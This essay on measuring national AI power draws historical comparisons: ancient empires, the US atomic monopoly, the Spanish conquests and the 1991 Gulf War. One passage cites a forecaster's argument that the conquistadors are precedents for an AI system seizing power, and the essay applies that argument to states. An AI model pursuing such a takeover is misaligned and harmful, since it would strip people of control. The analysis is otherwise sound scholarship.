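Computing power is the obvious starting point. The number of AI workers a state can run at once is roughly its computing power for running models divided by the amount each worker needs. This is different from the computing power used to train a model, and a state could train an excellent model yet have too few chips to use it widely. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether computing will become a decisive national resource. They estimated in early 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. But they thought output on this scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody had found the right way to use them.

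An index would also have to include model quality, but could not simply add it to the number of chips. Since late 2024, developers have been able to improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which takes more computing power. A state with more chips can therefore get better work out of the same model.

Diffusion, meaning how far a country's firms, ministries and armed forces use AI, may matter more than either. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on "the assimilation process". They compare AI to electricity, which factories at first used only to replace their central source of mechanical power. An index based on the number of power stations would have overrated countries whose factories had not yet changed.

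The remaining component is the ability to build physical things. AI may design a missile interceptor in a week, but a state still needs machine tools, materials and test ranges to field a thousand of them. Steel production, which CINC counts, was once a fair proxy for this ability. A modern version would have to measure products more directly, such as drones, chips, ships and electrical equipment.

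Combining the four components is as hard as measuring them. CINC takes an average, so strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. If weakness in one component of AI power instead limits the value of the others, it would be better to multiply them. For example, a leader might have four times its rival's computing power and models twice as good, but half the rate of adoption and a quarter of the manufacturing capacity. The average of these ratios is about 1.7, which suggests a comfortable lead, but their product is 1, which means parity.

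The most developed recent attempt, *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle 2026), covers only part of this. It models AI power on air power, where analysts sort combat aircraft into generations and expect a modern fleet to beat a larger but older one. It proposes four measures of power. One is a country's total computing power for AI in zettaFLOPS, a unit of 10²¹ calculations per second. The other three count the country's advanced models in the newest generation, in the last three generations, and in all generations. A separate measure, sovereignty, is the share of the computing power and models that comes from domestic sources. A country with 100 zettaFLOPS, 40 of them in data centres that a foreign government could cut off, would score 0.6 for computing.

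Separating power from sovereignty is useful, because neither CINC nor GDP measures how much of a country's capability depends on another country's permission. The aircraft analogy is less convincing. Each additional modern fighter strengthens an air force, but a country with one excellent model can run as many copies as its chips allow, so a second model of the same quality may add little. An old model also has little value once a newer one does the same work better and more cheaply, while old aircraft can still fly useful missions.

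Clancy and Naugle call their measures notional and leave calculating actual values to later work. They also assume that AI will become an instrument of national power and that total computing power determines how much of it a state has. In their model, skilled workers, electricity and water limit how fast AI capacity can grow. The four measures leave out how widely the armed forces have adopted AI and the capacity to manufacture weapons, so a country with vast data centres would score very well even if its navy made no use of them.

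Without data from a war between AI-equipped powers, researchers could test whether a measure of this kind predicts smaller outcomes that governments can already observe. These include how long a country takes to get a new drone from design to mass production and how quickly its agencies find and repair flaws in their own networks.

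## Earlier peaks of predominance, from Rome and Qing China to Britain and the United States in 1945

Imperial Rome and China under its last dynasty, the Qing (1644–1912), may each have held as large a share of world output as the United States did after 1991, but neither could send an army to most of the world. Victorian Britain could reach any coast but had a modest army. The United States in 1945 had wealth, global reach and the only atomic bombs, but it faced Soviet armed forces almost as large as its own.

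| | Share of world output | Margin over the next power | Reach | Length of the peak | Who stayed outside its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 1st–2nd centuries | Roughly 17–30%, judging by population | Large around the Mediterranean, but Han China had about as many people | Mediterranean and western Europe | About six centuries | Parthians, Germans, Picts |
| Qing China, 1820 | About 33% (28–37%) | Large in East Asia, negative at sea against Britain | East and Inner Asia | About 80 years | Russia, Japan, Burma, Vietnam, the European empires |
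| Britain, about 1880 | 9% (23% of manufacturing) | 2.4 times France's warship tonnage, but a smaller army | Every ocean and coast | About 80 years | The other great powers |
| United States, 1945 | 27% in 1950, probably more in 1945 | Over 4 times Soviet output, similar numbers of troops | Worldwide | Four years of atomic monopoly | The Soviet Union and the states it occupied |

### Rome

The Romans compiled no national accounts, so historians have to reconstruct them. Scheidel and Friesen (2009), in *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income*, estimated the empire's output at its mid-second-century height by adding up what its people must have consumed and, separately, what they earned. They checked both totals against the usual gap between average income and bare subsistence in other pre-industrial societies. The evidence for earnings is thin but consistent. In Egyptian papyri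 from two different centuries and in an imperial price edict of 301, a day's unskilled work bought 3.6 to 3.8 kilograms of wheat.

The three methods point to a Roman output worth nearly 50 million tonnes of wheat a year, for a population of about 70 million. Scheidel and Friesen think an error of more than 20 per cent is very unlikely, but they call the exercise "controlled conjecture", and all three totals depend on the same population figure. In *Roman economic performance and inequality* (2022), Scheidel says newer statistical modelling improves on the earlier estimates.

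No comparable total exists for the rest of the world, so population is the best guide to Rome's share of world output. Milanovic (2017), in *Income level and income inequality in the Euro-Mediterranean region*, gives the usual range for the early first century as 50 to 60 million Romans in a world of 200 to 300 million people, or 17 to 30 per cent. Income per head varied much less between pre-industrial societies than it does between countries today, so Rome's share of output was probably close to its share of people. If Romans were a fifth of humanity and a quarter richer than everyone else, they produced just under a quarter of the total.

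At the top of that range, Rome's share matched the American one in 1999. But a Chinese census in 2 CE counted almost 60 million people under the Han dynasty, so Rome had no lead over the second state. Rome could ignore this because the two empires were too far apart to fight. Its predominance was regional and long-lasting. In a chapter that Heller quotes in *Walter Scheidel, Approaching the Roman Economy*, Scheidel dates it from the second century BCE to the large losses of territory in the fifth and seventh centuries CE.

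Even some of Rome's neighbours stayed independent. The emperor Trajan took the Parthian capital, near modern Baghdad, in 116, but his successor gave up the conquest a year later. Rome may have stopped expanding partly because its government had little to spend. Scheidel and Friesen put imperial spending at about 5 per cent of output, the same share as in France in 1700.

### Qing China

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced 33 per cent of world output in 1820 and the United Kingdom 5 per cent. China's share was large mainly because it had about 380 million of the world's roughly one billion people. Maddison put Chinese income at $600 per head in 1990 prices. An error of 20 per cent in either direction would put China's share between 28 and 37 per cent. In 2018 Broadberry, Guan and Li estimated from output in farming, industry and services that income per head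 fell from about $1,100 in 1700 to about $600 in 1850. They agree with Maddison about the early nineteenth century, but in their account the Chinese had by then been getting poorer for a century.

Two decades later China lost the First Opium War to Britain. The war began in 1839, after Qing officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Britain never had much more than 10,000 soldiers in the field. The Qing army had some 800,000 men on paper, but most were scattered in small garrisons to keep order. British steamships towed warships up the Yangtze, and in July 1842 the expedition took Zhenjiang, where the river meets the canal that carried grain to Beijing. The Qing court then ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid an indemnity.

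Technology explains much of this. Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak*, which questions European military superiority in earlier centuries, accepts that the Industrial Revolution gave Europeans a real technological advantage from about 1800 to 1950. But the Qing government also controlled very little of China's wealth. Around 1840 the British government raised about £50 million a year, while recorded Qing taxes came to about 40 million taels of silver, or some £13 million, from perhaps fifteen times as many people. The true gap was smaller because local officials collected more that never reached the central accounts, but they did not spend that money on a navy.

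Britain also had limited aims, needing only to hold a few places that the Qing court could not do without, rather than conquer China. A state that reached a third of world output through AI would be far richer per head than Qing China, but its power would still depend on how much of that output its government could direct, and on whether a rival could cut off something vital, as Britain did when it blocked the Grand Canal.

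### Britain

By Maddison's estimate, the United Kingdom's own share of world output was only 9 per cent in 1870, when China's was still about twice as large. Britain's lead was in industry. Paul Bairoch, whose figures most historians use, put the British share of world manufacturing at 20 per cent in 1860 and 23 per cent in 1880, when the United States had 15 per cent. His totals include handicrafts, which he had to estimate from scattered evidence for China and India, so the early shares could be wrong by several percentage points.

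Britain's margin was wider at sea. In 1880 the Royal Navy had about 650,000 tons of warships and France, in second place, had 271,000. Tonnage is a rough measure in a period of fast change, because an obsolete ironclad counts as much as a new one of the same weight. Britain was behind on land, with about 367,000 soldiers and sailors in 1880, against 426,000 for Germany, 543,000 for France and 791,000 for Russia. The British government had hinted that the Danes would not fight alone, but it stayed out when Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark in 1864.

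Britain's lead faded without a defeat. By 1900 the United States had overtaken Britain in manufacturing, and by 1914 the German navy had nearly half the tonnage of Britain's.

### The United States in 1945

The United States probably produced less than half of the world's output in 1945, although writers often say it produced half. By Mark Harrison's figures for the war economies, it produced a little over half of the combined output of the main belligerents, and 4.3 times the output of the Soviet Union. Maddison's first post-war world total, for 1950, puts the American share of output at 27 per cent, while Bairoch puts its share of manufacturing at 45 per cent in 1953. The 1945 numbers are especially uncertain because so much of the output was weapons that had no market price.

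The United States built about 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, more than twice as many as the Soviet Union. Its navy had over 6,700 ships and landing vessels when Japan surrendered, including 99 aircraft carriers of all sizes. The two countries had similar numbers of people in uniform, about 12 million Americans and 11 million in the Soviet forces. The United States then demobilized, and by mid-1947 it had 1.6 million people under arms, while the Soviet army still occupied eastern Europe.

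### How often balancing failed

Most of what scholars believe about balancing comes from modern Europe, where no state managed to subdue all the others. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known modern theorist of the balance of power, claimed that hegemony has always led back to balance. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests that claim with eight studies of other systems, including Assyria, ancient India, China before unification, and the Mediterranean as Rome rose. In these cases the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance".

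They classify a system as hierarchical when one state dominates most of it militarily and politically, so Rome qualifies despite the Parthians. Such a state holds a more dominant position than the United States did after 1991, but it does not control the whole system.

The book's explanations overlap with Wohlforth's argument about why states leave balancing to others, but they go further. Sometimes several states sought to dominate at once, and a government could not tell which of them to fear. It might join a strong but distant power against a weaker neighbour and find it had helped the eventual winner. Victoria Hui, who wrote the chapter on ancient China, stresses that the rising state could itself weaken a coalition by buying off members one at a time or bribing their officials. Its rivals could in principle copy the reforms that had made it strong, but those reforms usually hurt powerful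 people at home, who blocked them. The state of Qin finished conquering its six main rivals in 221 BCE.

Two of the findings matter most for AI. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the size of empires depended heavily on how well rulers could govern and communicate over long distances, so a new technology of administration could change a system quickly. AI that made it cheap to tax, police and monitor a foreign population would be such a technology. They also found that expanding empires often created new opponents, because peoples on the frontier organised themselves into states in response. Europe's balance of power survived partly because Russia and later the United States joined it from the edges, but the present system covers the whole planet, so no outside power is left to join.

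Other researchers draw less stark conclusions from the long historical record. Wilkinson (2015), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System*, coded the distribution of power in East Asia every 25 years over nearly three millennia, up to 1850. He found that neither multipolarity, nor hegemony, nor universal empire was the norm. The political scientist Daniel Nexon, in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), concludes that the evidence in four books is inconsistent with the strong version of balance-of-power theory, but might be consistent with a weak version in which states try to balance but often fail.

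So an AI leader's rivals could not count on a coalition forming in time. The same history gives little reason to expect peace, though, since states such as Assyria and Qin became predominant by conquering their neighbours. But none of those neighbours could threaten to destroy the conqueror's capital within hours of being attacked, as some nuclear-armed states now can.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

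From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only state with nuclear weapons, the closest any state has come to the position that AI strategists describe. Allison (2024) recalls in *National Insecurity of AI* that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised President Truman to share the monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the three could supervise a global nuclear order. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which the United States would surrender its bombs only once the controls were running.

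The American atomic monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Each weighed about five tons and took a team of 39 men more than two days to assemble, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs. They expected it to kill up to 2.7 million people, compared with the some 27 million the Soviet Union had lost in winning the Second World War. They also expected it to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

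Some prominent Americans and foreigners still argued for using the advantage while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others proposed bombing the Russians at five o'clock today, he would ask "why not one o'clock?" In September 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could break up the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Truman publicly rejected preventive war the same day.

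The United States won few concessions from its atomic monopoly. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 with Soviet backing. That June the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, and Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin kept the blockade going for another ten months, until an airlift had made it pointless. But his forces did not shoot down the transport planes, and he did not invade western Europe. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason for this restraint, and Soviet exhaustion after the war may have been another.

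That fits a distinction that *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Stimson Center, 2026) draws between weapons that prevent a catastrophe and instruments that extract political concessions. Its evidence comes from four later crises, starting with Cuba in 1962, in which the weaker side or its patron also had nuclear weapons. The years before 1949 are a harder test for the argument because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, but even then the United States gained little from its monopoly.

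Some people think the United States had a decisive strategic advantage and failed to use it. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one participant argues that a four-year lead would have been enough and that a two-year lead probably would not. By his estimate, once the stockpile passed 100 weapons, killing people with atomic bombs cost about a tenth as much as firebombing them. That figure covers making the bombs, but not getting slow bombers past Soviet defences or occupying the country afterwards, the problems that worried Harmon's committee. Another participant suggests that Washington held back because killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence was politically unacceptable. He adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on what its owner is willing to do.

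The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. It was a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, built from a design supplied by spies, and American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. But the practical American advantage was still growing. By the end of 1950 the United States had about 300 weapons and the Soviet Union perhaps five, which helps explain why calls for preventive war peaked after the monopoly had ended. By 1953 the Soviet stockpile had reached about 120, and both countries had tested thermonuclear devices. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) uses this history to warn that a lead in AI could likewise bring a few years of great influence and then a more dangerous arms race.

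The comparison depends on whether a lead lasts long enough to be turned into usable force. In the 1940s, the United States needed more than the four years of its nuclear monopoly to do this, because factories made plutonium slowly and the Air Force had to train crews. A developer can copy an AI system onto every suitable chip it has in far less time. Four years might be ample if the system's main use were cyber-attack. But if the leader needed thousands of new interceptors or undersea sensors, building them could cause the same delay.

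### Conquest between societies that had developed apart

In all of these cases except Rome and Han China, the leading states knew a fair amount about each other. Technology gaps can be much larger, and more surprising, when societies meet after developing separately. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three such encounters to argue that a small force with a moderate advantage can sometimes conquer a much larger society. He is an AI forecaster, not a historian, and he was writing about an AI system seizing power for itself, but his argument applies equally well to a state.

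Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost the city, and came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and seized its ruler at a meeting after promising peace. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European troops, captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, against opponents who sometimes had more guns than he did.

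Kokotajlo thinks that technology explains only part of this. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, because he thinks they would have lacked the Europeans' experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had been seizing African ports for decades, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders and misjudged what they would dare to do. After readers objected that disease was a major reason the conquests succeeded, Kokotajlo limited his claim to times of chaos. He later withdrew that limit after reading three long histories of the subject.

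J. C. Sharman, a political scientist, gives technology much less credit for European expansion. In *Myths of military revolution* he points out that the new tactics and large armies that transformed war in Europe were absent from its expeditions overseas. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by winning local allies and deferring to the strong states they met. The London Review Bookshop's summary of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, adds two other factors, disease in the Americas and a supremacy at sea that Europeans gained because the large land empires took little interest in the sea. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of the book, Sharman thinks Europeans knew they stood little chance against the Asian empires.

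Recent historians of the Spanish conquests mostly side with him about allies. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight books and calls it a "misleading question" to ask how so few Spaniards won. The Tlaxcalans had long been at war with the Aztecs and joined the Spaniards because they found them useful. The historians Dyck reviews are wary of both disease and technology as explanations. Historians disagree about how many people smallpox killed in 1520. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* re-examines the early accounts in reply to the historian Brooks, who traced the story of devastation largely to a single Spanish friar. Church authorities destroyed many of the native records that might have settled the matter.

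Kokotajlo has a harder time explaining away the allies than the disease, and he doesn't really try, since he counts diplomacy among the conquistadors' skills. Cortés had 500 men of his own, but he led, or joined, a coalition that may have been as large as the army defending Tenochtitlan. Afonso best supports Kokotajlo's argument, because plague and civil war played no part in his victories. But he took only ports, and he failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea. In Mexico, too, conquest went much more slowly where there was no single capital to seize, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

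A state with a large AI lead would not surprise its rivals as Cortés surprised the Aztecs. The governments concerned watch each other constantly and train their engineers on much of the same published research, and some have nuclear weapons. But the leading state might find allies as Cortés did. Even with a modest share of world resources, it could win if enough other states expected to gain from its victory, as the Tlaxcalans expected to gain from his. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans.

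## The 1991 Gulf War as a case of a technology gap

In 1991 Iraq had a large, well-equipped army but no nuclear weapons, and an American-led coalition defeated it in six weeks with very few losses of its own. The war is probably the best modern evidence of what a technology gap can do on the battlefield. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the coalition spent the next five months moving troops and aircraft to the region. Unlike the Aztecs and the Spaniards, the two sides knew a lot about each other's weapons, but almost nobody foresaw how one-sided the fighting would be.

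### Forces, forecasts and losses

Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army, according to Monteiro, with more than 3,000 Soviet-designed tanks. During the war, American commanders thought Iraq had 547,000 men in and around Kuwait. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study that the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, estimated that only 200,000 to 220,000 were there when the ground attack began. The coalition had 795,000 troops, 540,000 of them American.

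The air campaign started on 17 January and lasted 43 days, and the main ground campaign took up only the final 100 hours, according to *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. During the bombing, two army corps moved secretly west through the desert, then swung round the end of the Iraqi border defences towards the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. One of these corps destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

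The coalition lost 240 soldiers, or about one in 3,300. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, calculates that this rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in its invasions of Poland and France. The most accurate published forecast of losses was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Some official projections were reportedly over 200 times too high.

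Many of these forecasters were leading analysts who had good data on both sides' equipment and could draw comparisons with earlier Middle Eastern wars. They still misjudged the effect of the gap by an order of magnitude. A government deciding whether to resist a state with a large AI lead would have less evidence, and could easily overestimate or underestimate the effect of that lead.

### The "revolution in military affairs"

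Many American officers and analysts took the victory as proof of a "revolution in military affairs", in which several new technologies had begun to work as one system. Sensors on aircraft and satellites find a target, and communications links pass its position to a headquarters, which assigns a weapon. A stealth aircraft, which is hard to detect on radar, can then get past the air defences and hit the target with a guided bomb at the first attempt. Satellite navigation lets troops cross open desert without getting lost. On this view, an army that does all this quickly can destroy its opponent from a distance, so the contest for information matters more than the tank battle.

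The idea dates from at least the late 1970s, when the Pentagon wanted to be able to stop a larger Soviet army in Europe without using nuclear weapons. William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, backed stealth aircraft and guided weapons, and a programme called Assault Breaker tested ways of finding and hitting tanks far behind the front. Soviet officers called this combination of finding and hitting targets a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned that these weapons were becoming almost as effective as nuclear weapons. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range military comparisons, took up the Soviet theory and promoted it in Washington. Perry later wrote one of the first influential articles crediting technology with the victory over Iraq.

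Only part of this system existed in 1991. Nine in ten of the weapons used were unguided, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The GAO found that aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed, although manufacturers had advertised one laser-guided bomb per target. Cloud, smoke, dust and humidity interfered with the sensors. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) concluded that many claims about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and guided bombs were overstated or impossible to verify.

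Eliot Cohen, who directed the Air Power Survey, thought a fundamental change in warfare was possible but would require investing more and reorganising the armed forces. Bloomgarden and Conetta quote his closing remark that "if a revolution is to occur, someone must make it".

### What the bombing did to the Iraqi army

According to the Survey, the Iraqi forces in and around Kuwait had lost about 48 per cent of their tanks, 30 per cent of their armoured troop carriers and just under 60 per cent of their artillery by the start of the ground attack, but the Republican Guard had lost less than 24 per cent of its tanks. The Iraqis still had about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles, and the Survey concluded that the loss of equipment had not directly decided the outcome.

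The political scientist Daryl Press goes further, arguing in a 2001 article that the bombing did not seriously weaken Iraqi ground forces' mobility, command and communications, supplies or morale, or seriously reduce their numbers. If he is right, air power cannot explain why they lost so badly. Monteiro cites another of Press's findings, that American casualties were no higher in engagements against larger Iraqi forces. If so, destroying some of the Iraqi tanks from the air probably saved few American lives directly.

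*Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a defence blog post, calls Press's evidence inconclusive. His argument is strongest for the Republican Guard. Its Tawakalna division moved to a new position on 24 February, fought there two days later and counterattacked. It could not have done this without working vehicles, orders and some will to fight. The argument is weaker for the conscripts on the border, who surrendered in large numbers after more than five weeks of bombing, although Biddle suggests they may never have wanted to fight.

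The bombing also led Iraqi crews to spend much of their time in nearby shelters, because they had learned that aircraft were targeting their vehicles. When American tanks opened fire, many crews assumed it was another air raid and stayed in the shelters, or left their vehicles to take cover. The Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty.

### Skill and the battle of 73 Easting

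Better tanks do not seem to have decided the ground war. Most of the Marines' tanks were 1960s models without the thermal sights that let crews in the Army's newer M1A1s see through darkness and dust, yet the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In regular mock battles at the US Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s nearly always lost to American soldiers playing a Soviet-equipped enemy.

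Poor Iraqi soldiering does not fully explain the coalition's low losses either. Biddle points out that Israel in 1967 and Britain against the Italians in 1941 also fought much less skilled armies, yet their loss rates were at least ten times the coalition's. He argues that technology and skill multiplied each other's effects. Mistakes were far more dangerous against the new weapons than against older ones, and the Iraqis made many.

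The best-documented example is a battle on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting. Three troops of an American cavalry regiment, with 68 armoured vehicles between them, came out of a sandstorm and attacked a larger Republican Guard brigade head-on. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire. In one sector, the Americans saw no return fire for the first 18 minutes.

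The Iraqis had parked their tanks on the surface behind heaps of loose sand, which American shells went through. On a flat plain, the heaps also showed the gunners where to aim. The Iraqi brigade had posted a few observers in front, but they gave no warning before the Americans destroyed their posts. The Americans had kept a tight formation through the storm, and 85 per cent of their shots hit.

After the war, researchers reconstructed the battle minute by minute. Biddle reran it in a US Army combat simulation, varying two Iraqi mistakes (badly prepared positions and the failure to warn), two American technologies (thermal sights and air supremacy) and the American formation.

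| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American formation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the real battle | Both | Concentrated | 2 |
| No warning only | Both | Concentrated | 5 |
| Poor positions only | Both | Concentrated | About 2 |
| Neither | Both | Concentrated | Almost 50 |
| Both | Air supremacy only | Concentrated | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Air supremacy only | Concentrated | 39 |
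| Both | Neither | Concentrated | 40 |
| Both | Both | Strung out | More than 25 |

Correcting one Iraqi mistake made almost no difference as long as the Americans had all their equipment. Correcting both raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50, more than 70 per cent of the force, and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. The value of the thermal sights also depended on the opponent, since without them the Americans lost 14 more vehicles against an enemy making both mistakes but 37 more against one that had received a warning.

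Good positions made so much difference because they cancelled the Americans' advantage in range. In the corrected version, each Iraqi tank waits in a pit, with only its commander looking out, and drives up a ramp to fire when he sees a target. In a sandstorm he can't see distant targets, so the tank stays in the pit, where the Americans' thermal sights can't detect it. The fight starts only when the Americans are close enough for both sides to see each other.

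The figure of almost 50 needs some caution. Every crew in the simulation performed to American standards unless the analysts deliberately introduced a mistake. The run without mistakes therefore put soldiers of American quality in Iraqi tanks, which is a much bigger change than correcting a few of the real brigade's mistakes. When the Army ran its own version, it assumed shallower pits that left the turrets exposed, and the Americans again won with few losses. Biddle also kept the American vehicles on their historical routes, though a commander who had lost ten vehicles in a few minutes might well have stopped and called for artillery.

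Press disputed the argument in 1997. He held that superior technology and superior skill were each enough to win, and that neither was necessary. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks fired on M1A1s from close range and still lost badly.

In his *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), Biddle replies that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits, so the battle was a poor test of skilled defenders, but the Iraqis still knocked out four M1A1s. He also objects that Press explains why the coalition won easily, when the puzzle is why it lost so few people.

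Both questions matter for AI. If Press is right, a state with much better equipment could count on winning. But it might be reluctant to fight a skilled opponent if, as Biddle's simulations suggest, it would lose most of its attacking force in the process of winning.

### If AI supplied the skill

The 1991 result could lead observers to overestimate the advantage that better equipment gives. Suppose one side's equipment is four times as good as its opponent's, its troops are four times as skilled, and the two multiply to give an overall advantage of 16 to 1. An observer who attributes all of this to equipment will expect the same advantage against the next opponent, but if that opponent's troops are equally skilled, the advantage is only 4 to 1. Real battles don't follow such a neat formula, but Biddle's simulations support the same conclusion. An AI lead that produced only better sensors,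 missiles and aircraft would therefore give a smaller advantage than the Gulf War suggests.

AI might also supply some of the skill. Armies build skill slowly, through years of exercises, and lose it when experienced people leave. If a developer built an AI system that could plan attacks, coordinate artillery with tanks and detect an enemy's mistakes, it could copy that system to every headquarters at once. The leader would then have an advantage in both technology and skill over opponents that are now equally skilled, and the gap could become wider than in 1991.

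The same systems could help the weaker side even more if it could get them. The two mistakes at 73 Easting were elementary, and an AI adviser could have told the Iraqi commander to dig his tanks in and to treat silence from his observers as a warning. He might not have acted on the advice, however. Saddam Hussein had long valued loyalty over competence in his officers because he feared a coup, and a ruler like that might not trust a machine to direct his army either.

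Recent research does not settle how good AI will be at this work. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy and military courses of action, and connect the answer to the possibility of a decisive advantage. They rely on interviews with senior national security figures rather than battlefield results. Danzig told them that a feast is no use to someone whose "jaw is wired shut", because he thinks adoption matters more than the technology.

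They also argue that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, can solve any problem where success is measurable, given enough data and computing power. But success in war is hard to measure in advance. Developers could train a system on millions of simulated battles, though the system would learn to win in the simulation, which may differ from a real war. The best forecasting methods available in 1990 overestimated coalition losses many times over, so a system trained on them might have advised against attacking.

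The war in Ukraine gives some evidence about newer technology. Small drones flying over the front can find vehicles that the thermal sights of 1991 would have missed, so the dug-in defence in Biddle's simulation would be harder to maintain today. But drones are cheap, both armies have used them in huge numbers, and neither won quickly. Biddle acknowledged that future weapons might overturn his conclusions.

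### What one war can show, and how rivals adapted

The Gulf War proves that a large army with modern weapons can collapse while inflicting very few losses on its attacker. It cannot show how often this would happen. It also cannot show how much of the result came from technology, because the coalition was far ahead in both equipment and skill, so Biddle had to use simulations to separate the two. Iraq also gave its enemies five months to prepare, fought without allies, and chose to defend open desert. Rochlin and Demchak report that some critics thought the fighting after the first few days looked more like a structured training exercise than a war.

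Biddle doesn't think the war was a fluke, because many armies are no more skilled than Iraq's was. He expected the United States to defeat them with equally low losses on other terrain. He also expected advancing technology to make the results of wars vary more, with very easy victories over unskilled armies and little change in wars between skilled ones.

Later campaigns strengthened American confidence in technology. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the Balkan wars of the 1990s reinforced the belief that the United States could achieve its goals largely through air power, even though local allies were fighting on the ground in Bosnia and Kosovo. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, about three quarters of its air weapons were precision-guided. US forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but then faced an insurgency against which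 those weapons were much less useful.

Other governments watched the Gulf War closely. In 1999 the Serbian army hid its tanks and set out decoys. Most of its armour survived 78 days of NATO bombing, but Serbia still had to give up Kosovo. The Indian general Krishnaswamy Sundarji reportedly concluded that no state should fight the United States without nuclear weapons.

China reacted most thoroughly. In 1993 its leaders told the armed forces to prepare for local wars "under high-technology conditions", and the missiles that now threaten American ships near its coast are one result. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) finds that Chinese military writers drew one main lesson from 1991, that the army, navy and air force need to fight together. They mentioned the quality of personnel but paid much less attention to the role of superior training. If Biddle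 is right about the importance of training, China copied the more visible part of the American advantage.

China took about two decades to make its coastal waters dangerous for American ships, and during that time the United States did not try to stop it by force. A rival that had just watched an AI-equipped army win a war like the Gulf War could not assume it would have that long. It might also need less time if it could copy or steal the decisive software.

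## Why materially superior states lose wars, and whether AI would change that

In the first half of the nineteenth century, states won almost nine in ten of their wars against much weaker opponents. In the second half of the twentieth they won about half, although their advantage in weapons had grown enormously. The Gulf War was one of the wins, but Iraq fought a better army in open desert. Most of the losses came against opponents who avoided that kind of battle, or in wars where the stronger side wanted something it could not take by force. AI could probably remove some causes of defeat, such as ignorance of the local language, but it is much less clear that AI could make a hostile population cooperate.

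Monteiro argues that unipolarity makes war between the unipole and minor powers more likely, because a minor power that falls out with the unipole has no rival great power to protect it.

### How often the weaker side wins

These win rates come from *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, and included a war if the stronger side's product was at least ten times the weaker's. A state can meet this threshold with only a little over three times as many people and soldiers as its opponent. In Vietnam, the American product was about 100 times North Vietnam's.

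The French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), a summary of his later book, gives the results by period. The table's last column comes from the original article and covers only wars for which he could establish both sides' strategies.

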